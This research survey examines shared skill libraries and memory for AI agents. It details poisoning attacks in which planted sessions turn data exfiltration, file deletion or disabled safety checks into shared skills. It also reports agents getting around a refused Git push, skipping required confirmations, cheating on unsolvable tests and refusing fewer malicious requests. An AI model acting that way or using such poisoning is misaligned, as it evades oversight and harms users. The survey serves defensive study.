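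This helps a user whose password has expired, because the work is saved and a colleague can apply it later. At another firm, an administrator may have withheld the credentials on purpose, so that no agent can send code anywhere without a person's approval. An agent there should stop and report the refusal. With the shared skill, it might instead package the code in a form that is easy to send elsewhere, or try another way to authenticate.

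This is an analysis of what the skill could do, and Ma and colleagues report no such harm. Many firms wouldn't mind, since a patch stays on the user's machine until somebody moves it. But the nightly test can't distinguish between the two firms. The trajectory records that the server refused the push, but often not why, so the reason is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. If the test counts a usable patch as a success, it will count it as one at both firms.

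Even if the rise to 32% in the safety category was real, it wouldn't show that the agents had become more careful. The safety tasks in *WildClawBench* include finding leaked credentials in a project's history and refusing dangerous commands, but the accepted skills were about pushing and copying repositories reliably.

A human reviewer who knows the firm's rules could reject the fallback. Alibaba Cloud's *SkillClaw × Nacos* describes how SkillClaw was later connected to Nacos, a registry where a new skill starts as a draft and is reviewed before publication. Operators can also roll a skill back. The default scanner checks for problems such as sensitive information and dangerous commands, so a harmless-looking fallback could pass it. In the demonstration, one user corrects the format of a weekly report over three rounds of conversation, and the result becomes a skill for the whole team. Nobody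 else's sessions went into that skill, so only a reviewer who asks whether the rest of the team wants the format would catch a mistake.

### What happens as the library grows

None of the evolver's three actions removes a skill, so a SkillClaw library tends to grow. Each addition gives agents one more description to consider when they choose a skill. The nightly test runs a new skill only on tasks relevant to it, so it can miss cases where agents choose the new skill over a better one on other tasks. The six-day trial accepted only a handful of new skills, too few to show whether this happens.

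Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, measured the effect at the software company Databricks. They tested two of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, on tasks where the relevant skills had already helped, then added skills written for other tasks. The average pass rate fell by 8 percentage points with 52 skills in the library, 14 points with 102 and 21 points with 202.

The paper calls the main cause skill shadowing, in which one skill's description draws the agent away from the right skill. In a task about counting coins in a Mario video, for example, agents repeatedly chose a general skill for extracting video frames, but more often they used no skill at all.

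| What the agent used | Share of sessions, helpful skills only | Share of sessions, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful skills | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one other skill | 0% | 8.9% | – | 9% |
| No skill | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

Multiplying each share by its pass rate gives an overall pass rate of about 47% with the small library and 27% with the large one. Suppose the agents had kept making their original choices but passed at the large library's rates. The result would have been

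0.88 × 45% + 0.12 × 7% ≈ 40%

So about 13 of the 20 points lost came from choosing differently, and the other 7 from doing worse after the same kind of choice. Song and Wei's own estimates are 14 and 7, but the 7 could be due to chance.

The two models failed in different ways. With 202 skills, Haiku used no skill in 66% of sessions, while Sonnet nearly always used one but chose at least one unhelpful skill in 14%. Sonnet's pass rate fell by 15 points and Haiku's by 26. Stronger models may handle large libraries better, though two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend.

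### Retiring skills that don't help

An operator can keep a library small by retiring weak skills. In *Library Drift*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write its own skills while working on 60 difficult programming tasks, and tested it on 40 others. They limited the library to 50 active skills, gave the model a guide to writing them, and retired those with poor results. Over 100 rounds, the share of test tasks it solved rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the final rounds.

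This is good evidence that a managed library can help, but it doesn't show that an unmanaged one decays, because 0.258 is the score before the model had any skills and no run removed both the limit and retirement. Doubling the limit to 100 skills barely changed the average gain, though results varied more between runs. Retiring skills too quickly did more damage. When the researchers judged skills after 20 uses instead of 100 and set a stricter standard, only two skills survived and the final score was slightly below the starting one.

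Their retirement rule has a weakness that matters for pooled feedback. Each skill gets the score

(successes − failures) / uses

and the curator retires it if the score is −0.10 or lower after at least 100 uses. That is the same as retiring any skill with a success rate of 45% or less. A skill that raises success on very hard tasks from 20% to 40% scores −0.20 and has to go. A skill that lowers success on easy tasks from 90% to 60% scores 0.20 and stays. In a shared library, the people with the hardest or most unusual work could lose the skills that help them most.

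In *Ratchet*, a longer version of the study, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that the rule measures correlation, not causation. They also tried the method on real software bugs, where the success rate rose from 0.65 to a peak of 0.87 within 20 rounds. The peak is a flattering measure because it comes from the best round.

*EvoMoSkill* (2026) describes a fairer comparison. The system keeps running each skill on the same fixed tasks and retires it if it does persistently worse than when it entered the library. A skill for hard tasks is therefore compared only with its own earlier results. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an edit that suits today's tasks can destroy something later tasks need. Its system analyses each category of task separately, limits the size of the library, and prevents the names of retired skills from being reused, although the same bad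 advice could still return under a new name.

### Admitting only traceable successes

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires stronger evidence before a skill library can change. It divides each trajectory into subtasks, each with one goal and one main source of evidence about whether it succeeded. A language model then judges whether the outcome was due to a skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or the way the result was measured. Only a successful subtask in which the agent discovered something reusable can lead to an update. Failures remain available for diagnosis but can't change a skill directly, whereas SkillClaw's evolver uses them to decide what to fix.

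Suppose an agent tries three wrong folders before finding the right one and finishing a report. A system that learns from the whole session might save all four steps. SkillsVote should keep only the reusable step, such as how to find the folder, and drop the failed attempts and details specific to that report.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two sets of programming and command-line tasks with three OpenAI models. SkillsVote modestly improved the overall score in all six combinations of model and task set, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. A simpler method, which turned completed trajectories into skills without tracing the cause of success, was less consistent, with results ranging from a loss of 4.1 points to a gain of 2.6.

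SkillsVote also has a separate agent search the library before each task and pass on only a few relevant skills. On the hardest command-line tasks, giving the working agent direct access to a library built during the test produced average gains of 3.3 points and losses of 6.7. With the search step, gains and losses were both 6.0 points, so the library had no net effect. Choosing the right skill remained difficult in a much larger collection of 79,141 skills, where the best model's first choice was right 70.7% of the time.

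Tracing a success to a particular step helps keep accidents and irrelevant detail out of a library, but it doesn't establish that every recipient would permit the step. The Git fallback could meet SkillsVote's conditions because the agent produced a usable patch and other agents could do the same, including those at a firm that had blocked the push on purpose.

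## Misleading sessions that become shared skills: the PoisonedEvolution experiments

Systems like SkillClaw turn users' sessions into instructions for everyone's agents, so someone might be able to plant a harmful instruction without access to the skill library. In *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an ordinary contributor could do this by supplying a few misleading sessions, an attack they call PoisonedEvolution.

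The contributor in these experiments can read the shared skills and add sessions to the pool, but can't edit a skill, read other people's sessions, or see the evolver's instructions. The evolver runs as its developers intended and writes the harmful rule itself. The rule then looks like any other advice in the library, and it does come from the operator's program.

### Three conditions for success

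A harmful rule gets into a skill only if all of these things happen:

- Inclusion: the misleading sessions pass any filters and reach the evolver.
- Attribution: the evolver credits the harmful behaviour with helping the task and treats it as a lesson for future tasks.
- Realisation: the rule survives when the evolver summarises the evidence and rewrites the skill.

Chen and colleagues consider attribution the main obstacle. Every session contains actions that a good evolver should ignore, such as mistakes and habits peculiar to one user. A misleading session affects other users only once the evolver draws a lesson from it, whereas a false document can mislead an agent as soon as the agent looks it up.

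The experiments support this. When three of 30 sessions contained the harmful behaviour but showed little link between it and the outcome, the evolver added the rule to the skill in 8 of 25 trials in one version and 11 of 25 in another. When the link was clear, it added the rule in all 25. Realisation can also fail. Two other ways of expressing the same behaviour succeeded in 18 and 0 of 25 trials, but they differed in more than one respect, so the cause is uncertain.

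### Results in two systems

The main test used SkillClaw's spreadsheet skill. In each trial, the evolver received 30 sessions, three of them misleading, and ran one round of learning. The researchers tested four harmful behaviours with six language models as the evolver.

They then repeated the attack on Trace2Skill, which works differently. It uses language models to analyse successful and failed sessions separately, then merges the lessons from both in several stages.

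| Harmful behaviour | Entered the skill in SkillClaw | Entered the skill in Trace2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Sending out confidential data | 137 of 150 | 101 of 150 |
| Deleting source files | 139 of 150 | 124 of 150 |
| Installing software from an untrusted source | 124 of 150 | 116 of 150 |
| Switching off safety checks | 146 of 150 | 28 of 150 |
| All four | 546 of 600 (91%) | 369 of 600 (61.5%) |

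The choice of evolver made a large difference in SkillClaw. Two models wrote the harmful rule in all 100 of their trials, while GPT-5.4 did so in 70, mainly because it usually rejected the untrusted software source.

The systems also differed in which behaviours they accepted. In this test, Trace2Skill was analysing failed sessions, so it looked for missing steps that would explain the failures, and it rarely treated switching off a safety check as such a step. SkillClaw's evolver accepted the same behaviour as workflow advice. An operator therefore can't assume that a behaviour one system rejects will be rare in another.

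A poisoned skill can still seem useful. With one such skill, an agent fully solved 20 of 100 ordinary spreadsheet tasks, compared with 18 without any skill. The difference is too small to show that the skill helped, but an operator who tested only task success would have had no reason to withdraw it.

### Recurrence as evidence

In smaller tests, Chen and colleagues varied the number of misleading sessions and the size of the pool.

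| Misleading sessions | Sessions in the pool | Trials in which the rule entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The attack's success rate rose most when the number of misleading sessions went from one to two. An evolver can treat one odd session as an accident, but two that agree can look like a pattern. Adding honest sessions did little to weaken the attack, and the drop from 25 successes to 22 could be due to chance. Hillel and colleagues' experiments also suggested that the number of false votes can matter more than their share of the total. The result for one misleading session in 100 adds little evidence, because even at the 20% success rate seen in the smaller pool, all five trials would fail about a third of the time.

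The evolver has a good reason to trust recurrence. Suppose a proposed lesson is as likely to be bad as good, and a session that supports it is right 70% of the time. If three independent sessions support the lesson, the probability that it is good rises to

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 93%

If one person produced all three sessions to make the same point, the second and third add no evidence and the probability stays at 70%. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves that, for two matching reports, no method that uses only the reports and their reliability can give the right answer both when they are independent and when they come from one source. The method also needs information about where the reports came from.

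A system that learns from pooled sessions has to rely on recurrence to tell a general improvement from one user's habit, and making that distinction was a main reason for pooling. But relying on recurrence lets anyone who can supply the same lesson several times manufacture the evidence that it is a general improvement.

Looking for suspiciously similar sessions is an unreliable defence. Bara had a language model estimate invented companies' revenues from short memos, then combined its reports as if they were independent. With one report, 94% of the method's 95% ranges contained the true figure. With 32 reports on the same memo, only 26% did, because the ranges had become far too narrow. A filter that grouped similar reports mostly responded to their wording. Changing the wording altered the average number of groups by 1.4, but quadrupling the number of real sources altered it by only 0.04.

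### How far the results reach

The harmful behaviours in Chen and colleagues' experiments used harmless test markers, such as a web address that received nothing. The researchers checked whether the rule appeared in the skill's text but never had an agent carry it out. An agent might refuse to follow such a rule or lack the permissions to do so.

Each trial also ended after one round of learning. Later rounds might remove the rule, but they might strengthen it, because agents that follow a bad skill produce new sessions that seem to confirm it.

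The researchers left SkillClaw's optional checks on sessions and new skills switched off. The check on new skills is off by default, but the 91% figure doesn't apply to an operator who uses both checks.

Koh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Feedback Becomes a Backdoor*, provide some evidence on how well a check before release keeps out harmful rules. They studied SkillOpt, which adopts a revised skill only if the revision scores higher on a set of test questions, and they falsified some of the reference answers it learned from. In one run, in which 10 of the 100 answers were false, the harmful rule repeatedly appeared in drafts but never passed the test. In three runs in which 30% of the 400 answers were false, it passed every time, even though the test questions were clean. The finished skills made the agent give the attacker's answer to all 200 questions that carried a particular tag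 and to none of the 200 that didn't. Such a rule doesn't affect ordinary test questions, so it can pass if the same draft also contains a change that raises the score.

A second study from August 2026, Luo, Wang and Shu's *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, reached a similar result using only ordinary requests to the agent. The planted rules survived five later updates based on honest sessions. However, the attack failed in all 120 tests when Koh and colleagues tried it on spreadsheet tasks with a different model.

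PoisonedEvolution has also had mixed results in another paper's tests. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPoison*, found that it produced the complete harmful rule in none of nine attempts on Trace2Skill and none of nine on another system, AutoSkill. In their larger tests, which measured agents' later answers, its success rate on Trace2Skill ranged from 11% to 94%, depending on the task. These attacks can work, but a high success rate on one spreadsheet skill does not reliably predict the risk in other systems.

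### Requiring independent support

Checking each session separately may not be enough, because sessions that are individually sound can be misleading as a collection. Zhang and colleagues developed an attack that used only sessions in which the agent had really succeeded, and the attack's success rate ranged from 18% to 96%.

Chen and colleagues therefore suggest checking who supports a lesson before it enters a shared skill. Their check requires support from at least three users in at least three clusters, which are groups of accounts or sessions that seem to have a common origin. It also rejects a lesson if one source supplied most of the evidence, and penalises heavily overlapping text. In a small pilot, this cut the attack's success from 25 of 25 trials to 0 of 25.

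However, the pilot was an easy test. All the misleading sessions in a trial came from one cluster, and a rule that requires three clusters should always stop an attacker who has one. The researchers also assumed that the clusters were already known. In practice, the operator has to work them out, and coordinated false accounts might look independent. The check also accepted an honest lesson supported by five varied sessions, but a single example can't show how often it would block good lessons.

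A stricter approach is to ask several users to approve the exact text. In Jiang, Bai and colleagues' *PerMIT* (2026), a system for shared memory, other users can rely on an entry without checking it themselves only after N identities have each approved it. If nobody formally disputes a bad entry, its chance of getting through is at most

(1 − q)^(N − f)

where q is the chance that an honest reviewer catches it and f is the number of false identities. Suppose q is 80% and the attacker has two false identities. If the system requires three approvals, one honest reviewer has to make a mistake, which happens 20% of the time. If it requires ten, eight have to, and the chance falls to about one in 390,000. But an attacker with ten false identities needs no mistakes at all.

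The formula also assumes a minimum q for each reviewer even after others have missed the problem, but reviewers who rely on the same language model may miss the same problems. In a simulated community of 120 users, raising the requirement from 3 approvals to 14 cut the upper limit on the overall risk 58-fold and required 0.64 extra approvals per user. Further increases help less because a panel can also wrongly clear a bad entry after a dispute, and only better reviewers or a better panel can reduce that risk.

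### The price of a false account

Any rule that counts accounts depends on how hard it is to open several. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes a market in text-message verification, which many websites use to confirm that a new account belongs to a person. In the year to July 2025, the average price of a verification was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $4.93 in Japan. At the American price, three accounts would cost 78 cents. Some purchased verifications fail, and an agent open only to a company's employees would be harder to infiltrate than a public website.

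False accounts are also a problem for AI services. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities of its model Claude. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed its copying requests with unrelated ones to avoid detection. The companies wanted Claude's answers and weren't trying to change what it learned, but a network that size could easily pose as three separate users.

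Anthropic identified the campaigns partly through internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. An operator could use the same signals to group accounts into clusters. A requirement for three clusters would be much harder to meet than one for three users. But honest colleagues often share an office network and a company payment account, so the operator might count a whole firm as one source.

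### Rare but honest needs

A check for independent support can also block lessons that only a few people need. Suppose a blind employee who uses a screen reader repeatedly asks the agent to add a text description to every chart. If only two people needed that lesson in a group the size of SkillClaw's eight-user trial, it could never gain three supporters.

Larger pools help only up to a point. Suppose each round of learning uses 30 sessions from 30 randomly chosen users, and everyone who has a particular need shows it in their session. If 20% of users have the need, at least three of them will appear in a round 96% of the time. If 2% have it, this happens only 2% of the time. An attacker with three convincing accounts would reach three every time. Letting evidence build up over ten rounds would raise the 2% group's chance to 94%, but would also give an attacker with one account more time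 to open others.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict in image classifiers. A defence that removes unusual training examples as possible poison also removed legitimate examples from minority groups, and accuracy for the worst-served group was 41%, compared with 55% when those examples stayed in. Methods that give unusual examples more weight to help minorities also amplified poisoned examples, which in one case raised an attack's success rate from 0% to over 97%. Skill libraries learn differently, so these numbers don't carry over, but rarity alone can't separate an attacker from an unusual user there either.

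The operator could store a rare lesson only for the person who needs it rather than in the shared skill. That protects everyone else, but other people with the same need won't benefit. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own memory system, which can store a lesson for one user or for all users but not for a team.

### Tracing a rule to its sources

Provenance, the record of which contributors and sessions a learned rule came from, would help an operator investigate a suspicious skill. A certificate showing that the operator's own evolver wrote the skill would not help, because the evolver writes poisoned skills too. Chen and colleagues recommend recording the sessions for and against each rule, the clusters those sessions came from, the version of the evolver and the exact change it made. *From Interaction Traces to Persistent Skills* (2026) describes a working system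 that keeps provenance records and old versions of each skill, so at least part of this recommendation is practical.

These records matter most after an attack. If an operator bans a false account and deletes its sessions, the rules learned from them stay in the library. *SkillJack* (2026) recommends passing provenance on to every skill derived from a session, so that removing the session triggers a review of those skills.

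Provenance can reveal a common source, but as Bara points out, it can't rule out a hidden one. Contributors can lie about where their evidence came from. Honest users can also unknowingly share a mistake, for example if they all followed the same faulty online tutorial.

Operators can also limit the damage from skills that get past these checks. *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026) warns that systems like SkillClaw may mistake malicious patterns for users' preferences, and recommends tracking authors' reputations, restricting what scripts can do, and asking users to confirm sensitive actions. Tracking reputations offers little protection here because the operator's evolver writes the skills. Confirmation works less well against instructions written into a skill than against those an agent finds on a website. Restricting permissions is more dependable, because an agent that has no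 way to send files outside the firm can't leak them, even if it follows a malicious skill.

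## One user's convention becomes another user's error

Someone asks a hospital's data agent to count the patients from "last year" and explains that this means the past 12 months. The agent correctly answers 2 and stores the exchange. A colleague later asks for last year's patients, meaning the calendar year. The right answer is 0, but the agent applies the stored definition and reports 2.

*No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an example like this to introduce cross-user contamination, in which an agent harms one user by reusing something that was right only for another. The first user asked a sensible question and got a correct answer, and nobody tried to mislead the agent, so a filter for malicious content would find nothing.

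To identify contamination, the researchers give the agent the same task with and without the earlier user's entry in its shared memory. Without this comparison, they couldn't tell whether a wrong count came from the entry or was the model's own mistake. They classify a change in the agent's behaviour as contamination only if it harms the later user, because a shared memory is supposed to change what the agent does for other people.

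An earlier user's convention can affect what the agent takes a request to mean, how it handles the data, or which procedure it follows.

| What carries over | Earlier user's request | Effect on a later user |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Treat microbiology cultures as lab tests, for a clinical dashboard | A list of the five most frequent lab tests includes cultures |
| Data handling | Report hospital visits only as "zero" or "nonzero", for internal dashboards | A user who asks how many visits a patient made gets "nonzero" instead of 1 |
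| Procedure | Count each medical procedure once per patient, for a utilisation review | A user who wants the three most frequent procedures gets the wrong ranking |

### How often conventions carried over

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions, each reasonable for the user who introduced it. They tested 25 of them on EHRAgent, which answers questions about patient records by writing code to query a database. EHRAgent stores each question with the code that answered it, and looks up similar past questions when it gets a new one. They tested the other nine on an agent in a simulated workspace on Slack, a messaging service. This agent could see its past conversations with every user. Both agents used GPT-4o.

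The researchers paired each convention with up to three tasks that the agent could do without it, and ran each pair three times. Adding the convention affected 59.6% of runs on MIMIC-III (a database of intensive-care records), 70.7% on eICU (a similar database), and 57.4% in Slack.

These rates don't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks related to the conventions. EHRAgent also retrieved the four most similar entries from a memory of only five, so it nearly always retrieved the convention. In a memory with thousands of entries, most requests would not retrieve an unsuitable one. If, say, 2% did and 60% of those went wrong, contamination would affect 1.2% of requests, so someone who asked 80 questions a week would still get about one wrong answer.

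The experiment was also small, with at most 102 different pairs. Running one pair three times gives much weaker evidence than running three different pairs, because the agents ran at the setting that makes a model's output most repeatable.

The Slack figure measures something slightly different from the other two. For the databases, Yang and colleagues compared the agent's output with the correct answer. For Slack, they had GPT-4o judge whether the agent had followed the earlier user's convention. One convention was to end summaries with an "Action item:" line, which might annoy a later user but is hardly an error.

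Companies already use agents in settings where this could happen. OpenAI's *Inside our in-house data agent* describes an agent that has a continuously learning memory and serves teams from engineering to finance. Such teams can easily mean different things by the same word.

### Why cleaning the text often failed

Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that cleans each interaction before the agent stores it. A language model rewrites the record, keeping the task, the facts and the solution steps, and removing local definitions, formatting requests and personal ways of working. If the model can't separate what to keep from what to remove, the agent stores nothing from that interaction. The table gives the share of runs affected before and after cleaning.

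| What carries over | MIMIC-III | eICU | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 59% → 28% | 89% → 63% | 83% → 0% |
| Data handling | 69% → 47% | 67% → 7% | 20% → 7% |
| Procedure | 44% → 41% | 64% → 50% | 67% → 7% |
| All conventions | 60% → 41% | 71% → 33% | 57% → 6% |

In Slack, the shared memory held only text, so the agent could no longer follow a convention once the cleaner had deleted it. EHRAgent also stored the code it had written for the earlier user. The cleaner removed the convention from the stored question but left it in the code, which the agent then reused for another user.

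In one case, the earlier user wanted the size of the change between a patient's first and last respiration readings, regardless of direction. The agent wrote code that subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning removed the mention of size from the stored question, but a later user who asked for the change still got 26 instead of −1. The code was probably wrong for the first user too, because that range usually differs from the change between the first and last readings. Stored code can therefore pass on ordinary bugs as well as local conventions.

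Cleaning cut data-handling errors to 7% on eICU but only to 47% on MIMIC-III, seemingly because the agent relied more heavily on old code for MIMIC-III. That database spreads its records over 17 tables, and more than half of the queries need at least three joins between tables. Yang and colleagues' explanation is that such queries are hard to write from scratch, so the agent copied more. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) reports similar behaviour among programming agents working with real project histories. In 115 failures on tasks that agents could do without memory, they tended to follow a remembered solution without reassessing whether it suited the task.

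Procedures were the hardest to remove. Yang and colleagues argue that a procedure shapes the whole program, leaving no single line to delete. But one of their examples, the rule that counts each medical procedure once per patient, is a single expression, COUNT(DISTINCT subject_id), which a code check could flag.

They also suggest having the agent write new code from the cleaned question instead of reusing the old code, but they didn't test this. It should remove more of the convention, but the agent would lose the worked example, which is most useful for difficult queries. They also don't report how much useful knowledge their own cleaning removed.

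### Wrong answers that look right

On eICU, 98% of the failures were silent errors, meaning wrong answers that looked like any other result, and in the rest the agent gave no answer. On MIMIC-III it gave no answer in 41% of failures, apparently because altered code is more likely to crash on a complicated database. Multiplying the silent shares by the overall failure rates gives silent errors in about 69% of eICU runs and 35% of MIMIC-III runs. Cleaning cut the eICU figure to about 28%.

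A user will notice a missing answer and can ask again, but someone who receives 2 instead of 0 has no reason to doubt it. The operator's logs may not reveal the error either. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (2026) points out that standard logs of such a case show only a successful tool call. In a small test on Llama-3.1-8B, an older model, inherited preferences still affected the agent after ten turns in all ten runs, whereas the model had corrected inherited false facts every time. A model may know from its training that a fact is false, but it can't tell from general knowledge whether this user wants the calendar year.

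A user who can't see the error may thank the agent, as Kongsilp's simulated customers did, and the operator then has another session that seems to confirm the definition.

### Evidence from newer models

GPT-4o was already an old model when Yang and colleagues published their results in April 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on a newer one. Related studies suggest that newer models still apply local lessons too widely, though how often they do so varies a great deal.

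The closest test is *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It showed agents other users' preferences alongside the current user's, labelled each with its owner, and told the agents to prioritise the current user's. Across four models, including DeepSeek v4-flash and Gemini 3 Flash, the agent had clearly used somebody else's preference in about 3.4% of the tasks it failed with other people's preferences in view. The rate ranged from 0.3% to 10.7%, depending on the model and the test. In one case, a user's memory specified extra ice in a milk tea, but the agent ordered it hot because another user had done so, and attributed the choice to the recipient's own past preference.

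These percentages are shares of failures, not of all runs, so they aren't comparable with Yang and colleagues' rates. They may be too low, since the audit counted only cases that a language model flagged and then confirmed three times. But they show that labelling a preference with its owner doesn't always prevent misuse.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, found much larger effects in recent Claude models, even though each agent had only one user. During low-risk chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, the user told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, and the agent wrote itself a note. In later high-stakes tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check in 35% to 81% of runs, compared with under 1% without memory. Of the 599 notes the researchers rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction.

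The scope of a lesson is the set of people and situations for which it is valid and permitted. (A lesson that is valid for everyone can still reveal something private, but that is a separate problem.) Ding and colleagues propose that writing to a shared memory should never silently widen a lesson's scope. An agent breaks that rule if it shortens "don't ask me about this clean-up" to "don't ask". Even when a note is accurate, an agent can apply the lesson too broadly. When given the original conversation instead of a note, the two Claude models still skipped checks in 10% to 60% of runs.

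More capable models were not reliably safer. Liang and colleagues also had agents take notes while correctly updating outdated software tests. These notes raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74% on later programming tasks that no agent could complete honestly, but barely changed the rate for Fable 5, a stronger model.

In a smaller experiment, Gupta, Krier and Matlin (*When Goals Leak Across Relationships*, 2026) had one agent serve two clients with opposite aims. They examined 150 decisions that the agent got right when it had only one client's aims to consider. When both clients shared its conversational memory, the agent departed from the current client's aim in 22% of those decisions. The model had only 7 billion weights, so a larger one might keep the clients' aims separate more reliably.

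### When a colleague's convention should carry over

Some of what Yang and colleagues count as contamination might be correct behaviour. One of their Slack conventions is that the #general channel is only for official announcements. A later user asks the agent to post a survey in the channel with the most members, which is #general. The agent posts it in #random instead, halving the survey's reach. This is an error if the earlier user was only expressing a preference, but if the workspace has such a rule, the agent is right and the later user doesn't know about it. In the example dialogue, the agent states the rule and the user only agrees, so the record contains no evidence that anyone with authority made it.

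Another user "was told" that the costs in eICU can be about half the actual total. If that is true, every other user is getting misleading figures, so the agent shouldn't dismiss the remark as one person's convention. It should ask whoever maintains the database.

In *LoSoNA* (2026), a test for agents in group chats, an agent passes if it infers the group's unstated norm from the conversation and adapts to it.

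The sentence "#general is only for announcements" would look the same in a log whether it expressed a firm-wide rule, a team's habit or a personal preference.

| What the user is stating | Who should inherit it | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|
| A firm-wide rule | Everyone at the firm | The written policy, or confirmation from an administrator |
| A team's habit | Members of the team, for the team's work | The team's members follow it and other teams don't |
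| A personal preference | Only that user | Close colleagues do something else |

An agent can't tell a rule from one team's habit by counting how often a statement appears, because a rule that took effect this morning may appear only once and a busy team's habit may appear constantly. Knowing who made the statement would help, but *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) cites evidence that memory systems designed for one user can confuse speakers in group conversations.

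The agent also has to take account of what a convention is for. Many of Yang and colleagues' database conventions come with a purpose, such as "for our utilization review". If a user introduces a counting rule for that review, the agent should probably also apply it for a coworker on the same review, but the user may not want it in next week's research paper. Giving each user a private memory would stop one user's conventions from affecting another's work, but the coworker wouldn't get the rule, and the agent might still apply it to the paper.

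*Who Remembers What?* gives some evidence, in tests of recent Claude and GPT models, that knowledge of how to do a task carries over between users much better than preferences do. When the researchers replaced the current user's stored entries with another user's, the agents completed about as many tasks as before. But they followed only 21% to 33% of the current user's preferences for documents, compared with 76% to 95% when they had that user's own entries.

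Sharing a convention is safest when the agent can check it against something its users have in common. GitHub (2026), which hosts software projects, describes how one agent of its assistant Copilot learned a project's logging format during a code review. A second agent then applied the format, and a third used it to find the right log file. The format belonged to the project, so it was valid no matter who had mentioned it.

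According to GitHub's *Copilot Memory*, Copilot stores each such fact with references to the supporting code, and checks those references against the current code before using the fact. Only the actions of users who are allowed to change the project can create these facts. Personal preferences, which GitHub added in May 2026, apply across a user's projects and don't affect anyone else.

But code can't confirm what a colleague means by "last year". When no evidence settles whether a convention applies, the agent has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that the convention applies to the new user, W the cost of applying it wrongly, and I the cost of wrongly ignoring it. Applying it has the lower expected cost when (1 − p)W is less than pI, which means

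p > W / (W + I)

Suppose a silent miscount is four times as bad as making a colleague repeat a definition. The agent should then carry the definition over only if it is more than 80% sure that the definition applies. Ignoring a rule against posting patients' names when it applies might be 20 times as bad as obeying it when it doesn't, so the agent should follow the rule even if the chance that it applies is only 5%.

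The agent can often avoid the choice by stating its assumption. "Two patients in the past 12 months, none in the last calendar year" answers both users correctly and shows them which definition the agent used for each count.

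## Norms that change though nobody decided to change them: the misevolution experiments

In the hospital example, one user's definition reached another user in a single step. What an agent treats as acceptable can also change gradually, without anyone with authority deciding to change it. This is called norm drift, and it can happen as the agent learns which behaviour seems to succeed.

Agents that learn are supposed to change, but three questions help to tell drift from legitimate learning: did anyone with authority approve the change, could the people it affects see it, and can the operator reverse it? Suppose a shop's agent starts refunding every order under €20 without asking for a reason. If a manager set that policy, staff and customers can read it, and one edit restores the old policy, the change is legitimate learning. If the agent started because refunds earned good ratings, the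 change is norm drift, even though customers see the same behaviour.

A change counts as approved only if someone approved the new behaviour itself, not just the update that produced it. OpenAI approved the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but nobody decided that the model should become more sycophantic. Answering the questions also doesn't establish whether a change is good, since a manager can approve a bad policy and an agent's behaviour can improve without anyone deciding that it should.

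### Four ways an agent can change itself

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that improve through their own work. They call it "misevolution" when this process leads to unintended and harmful behaviour, and they looked for it in four parts of an agent.

| What changes | How the agent learns | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | It trains on tasks that it generated itself | Safety scores fell in every model tested |
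| Memory | It keeps lessons from earlier tasks | Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools | It writes tools and reuses them later | Eight models acted unsafely in 65.5% of later tasks on average |
| Workflow | It rearranges its steps to score higher on coding tasks | Refusals of malicious coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The rows come from different models and tests, so the rates don't show which route is most dangerous.

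The workflow result shows how a harmless-looking change can do damage. The improved workflow generated three answers to each request and picked the best one. The best answer to an ordinary programming task is usually the most complete program, but when the request is to build a spam network, the most complete program is also the most harmful.

Self-training had a similar effect without harmful examples. In one system, the model solved programming problems it had set itself. Shao and colleagues checked this data for one model and found nothing unsafe, but safety scores still declined gradually over 200 training steps, so no single step would have looked like the cause.

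### Fewer refusals after fixing bugs

The main memory experiment used SE-Agent, a programming agent, with the model Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked on 50 real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down strategies from its attempts. This raised the share of bugs it fixed from 46% to 60%.

The researchers then gave the model 160 requests for malicious programs, with and without those strategies in its prompt. In a further test, they added a warning that the memories were only for reference and that the agent had to decide for itself. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

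| Response | No memory | With memory | With memory and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 159 | 87 | 107 |
| Carried out the malicious request | 1 | 33 | 21 |
| Neither | 0 | 40 | 32 |

The warning recovered less than a third of the lost refusals, though it didn't reduce the number of bugs the agent fixed.

This comparison changed the prompt as well as the memory. The prompt became longer and encouraged the agent to use the strategies it had learned, and either change could have made the model less careful.

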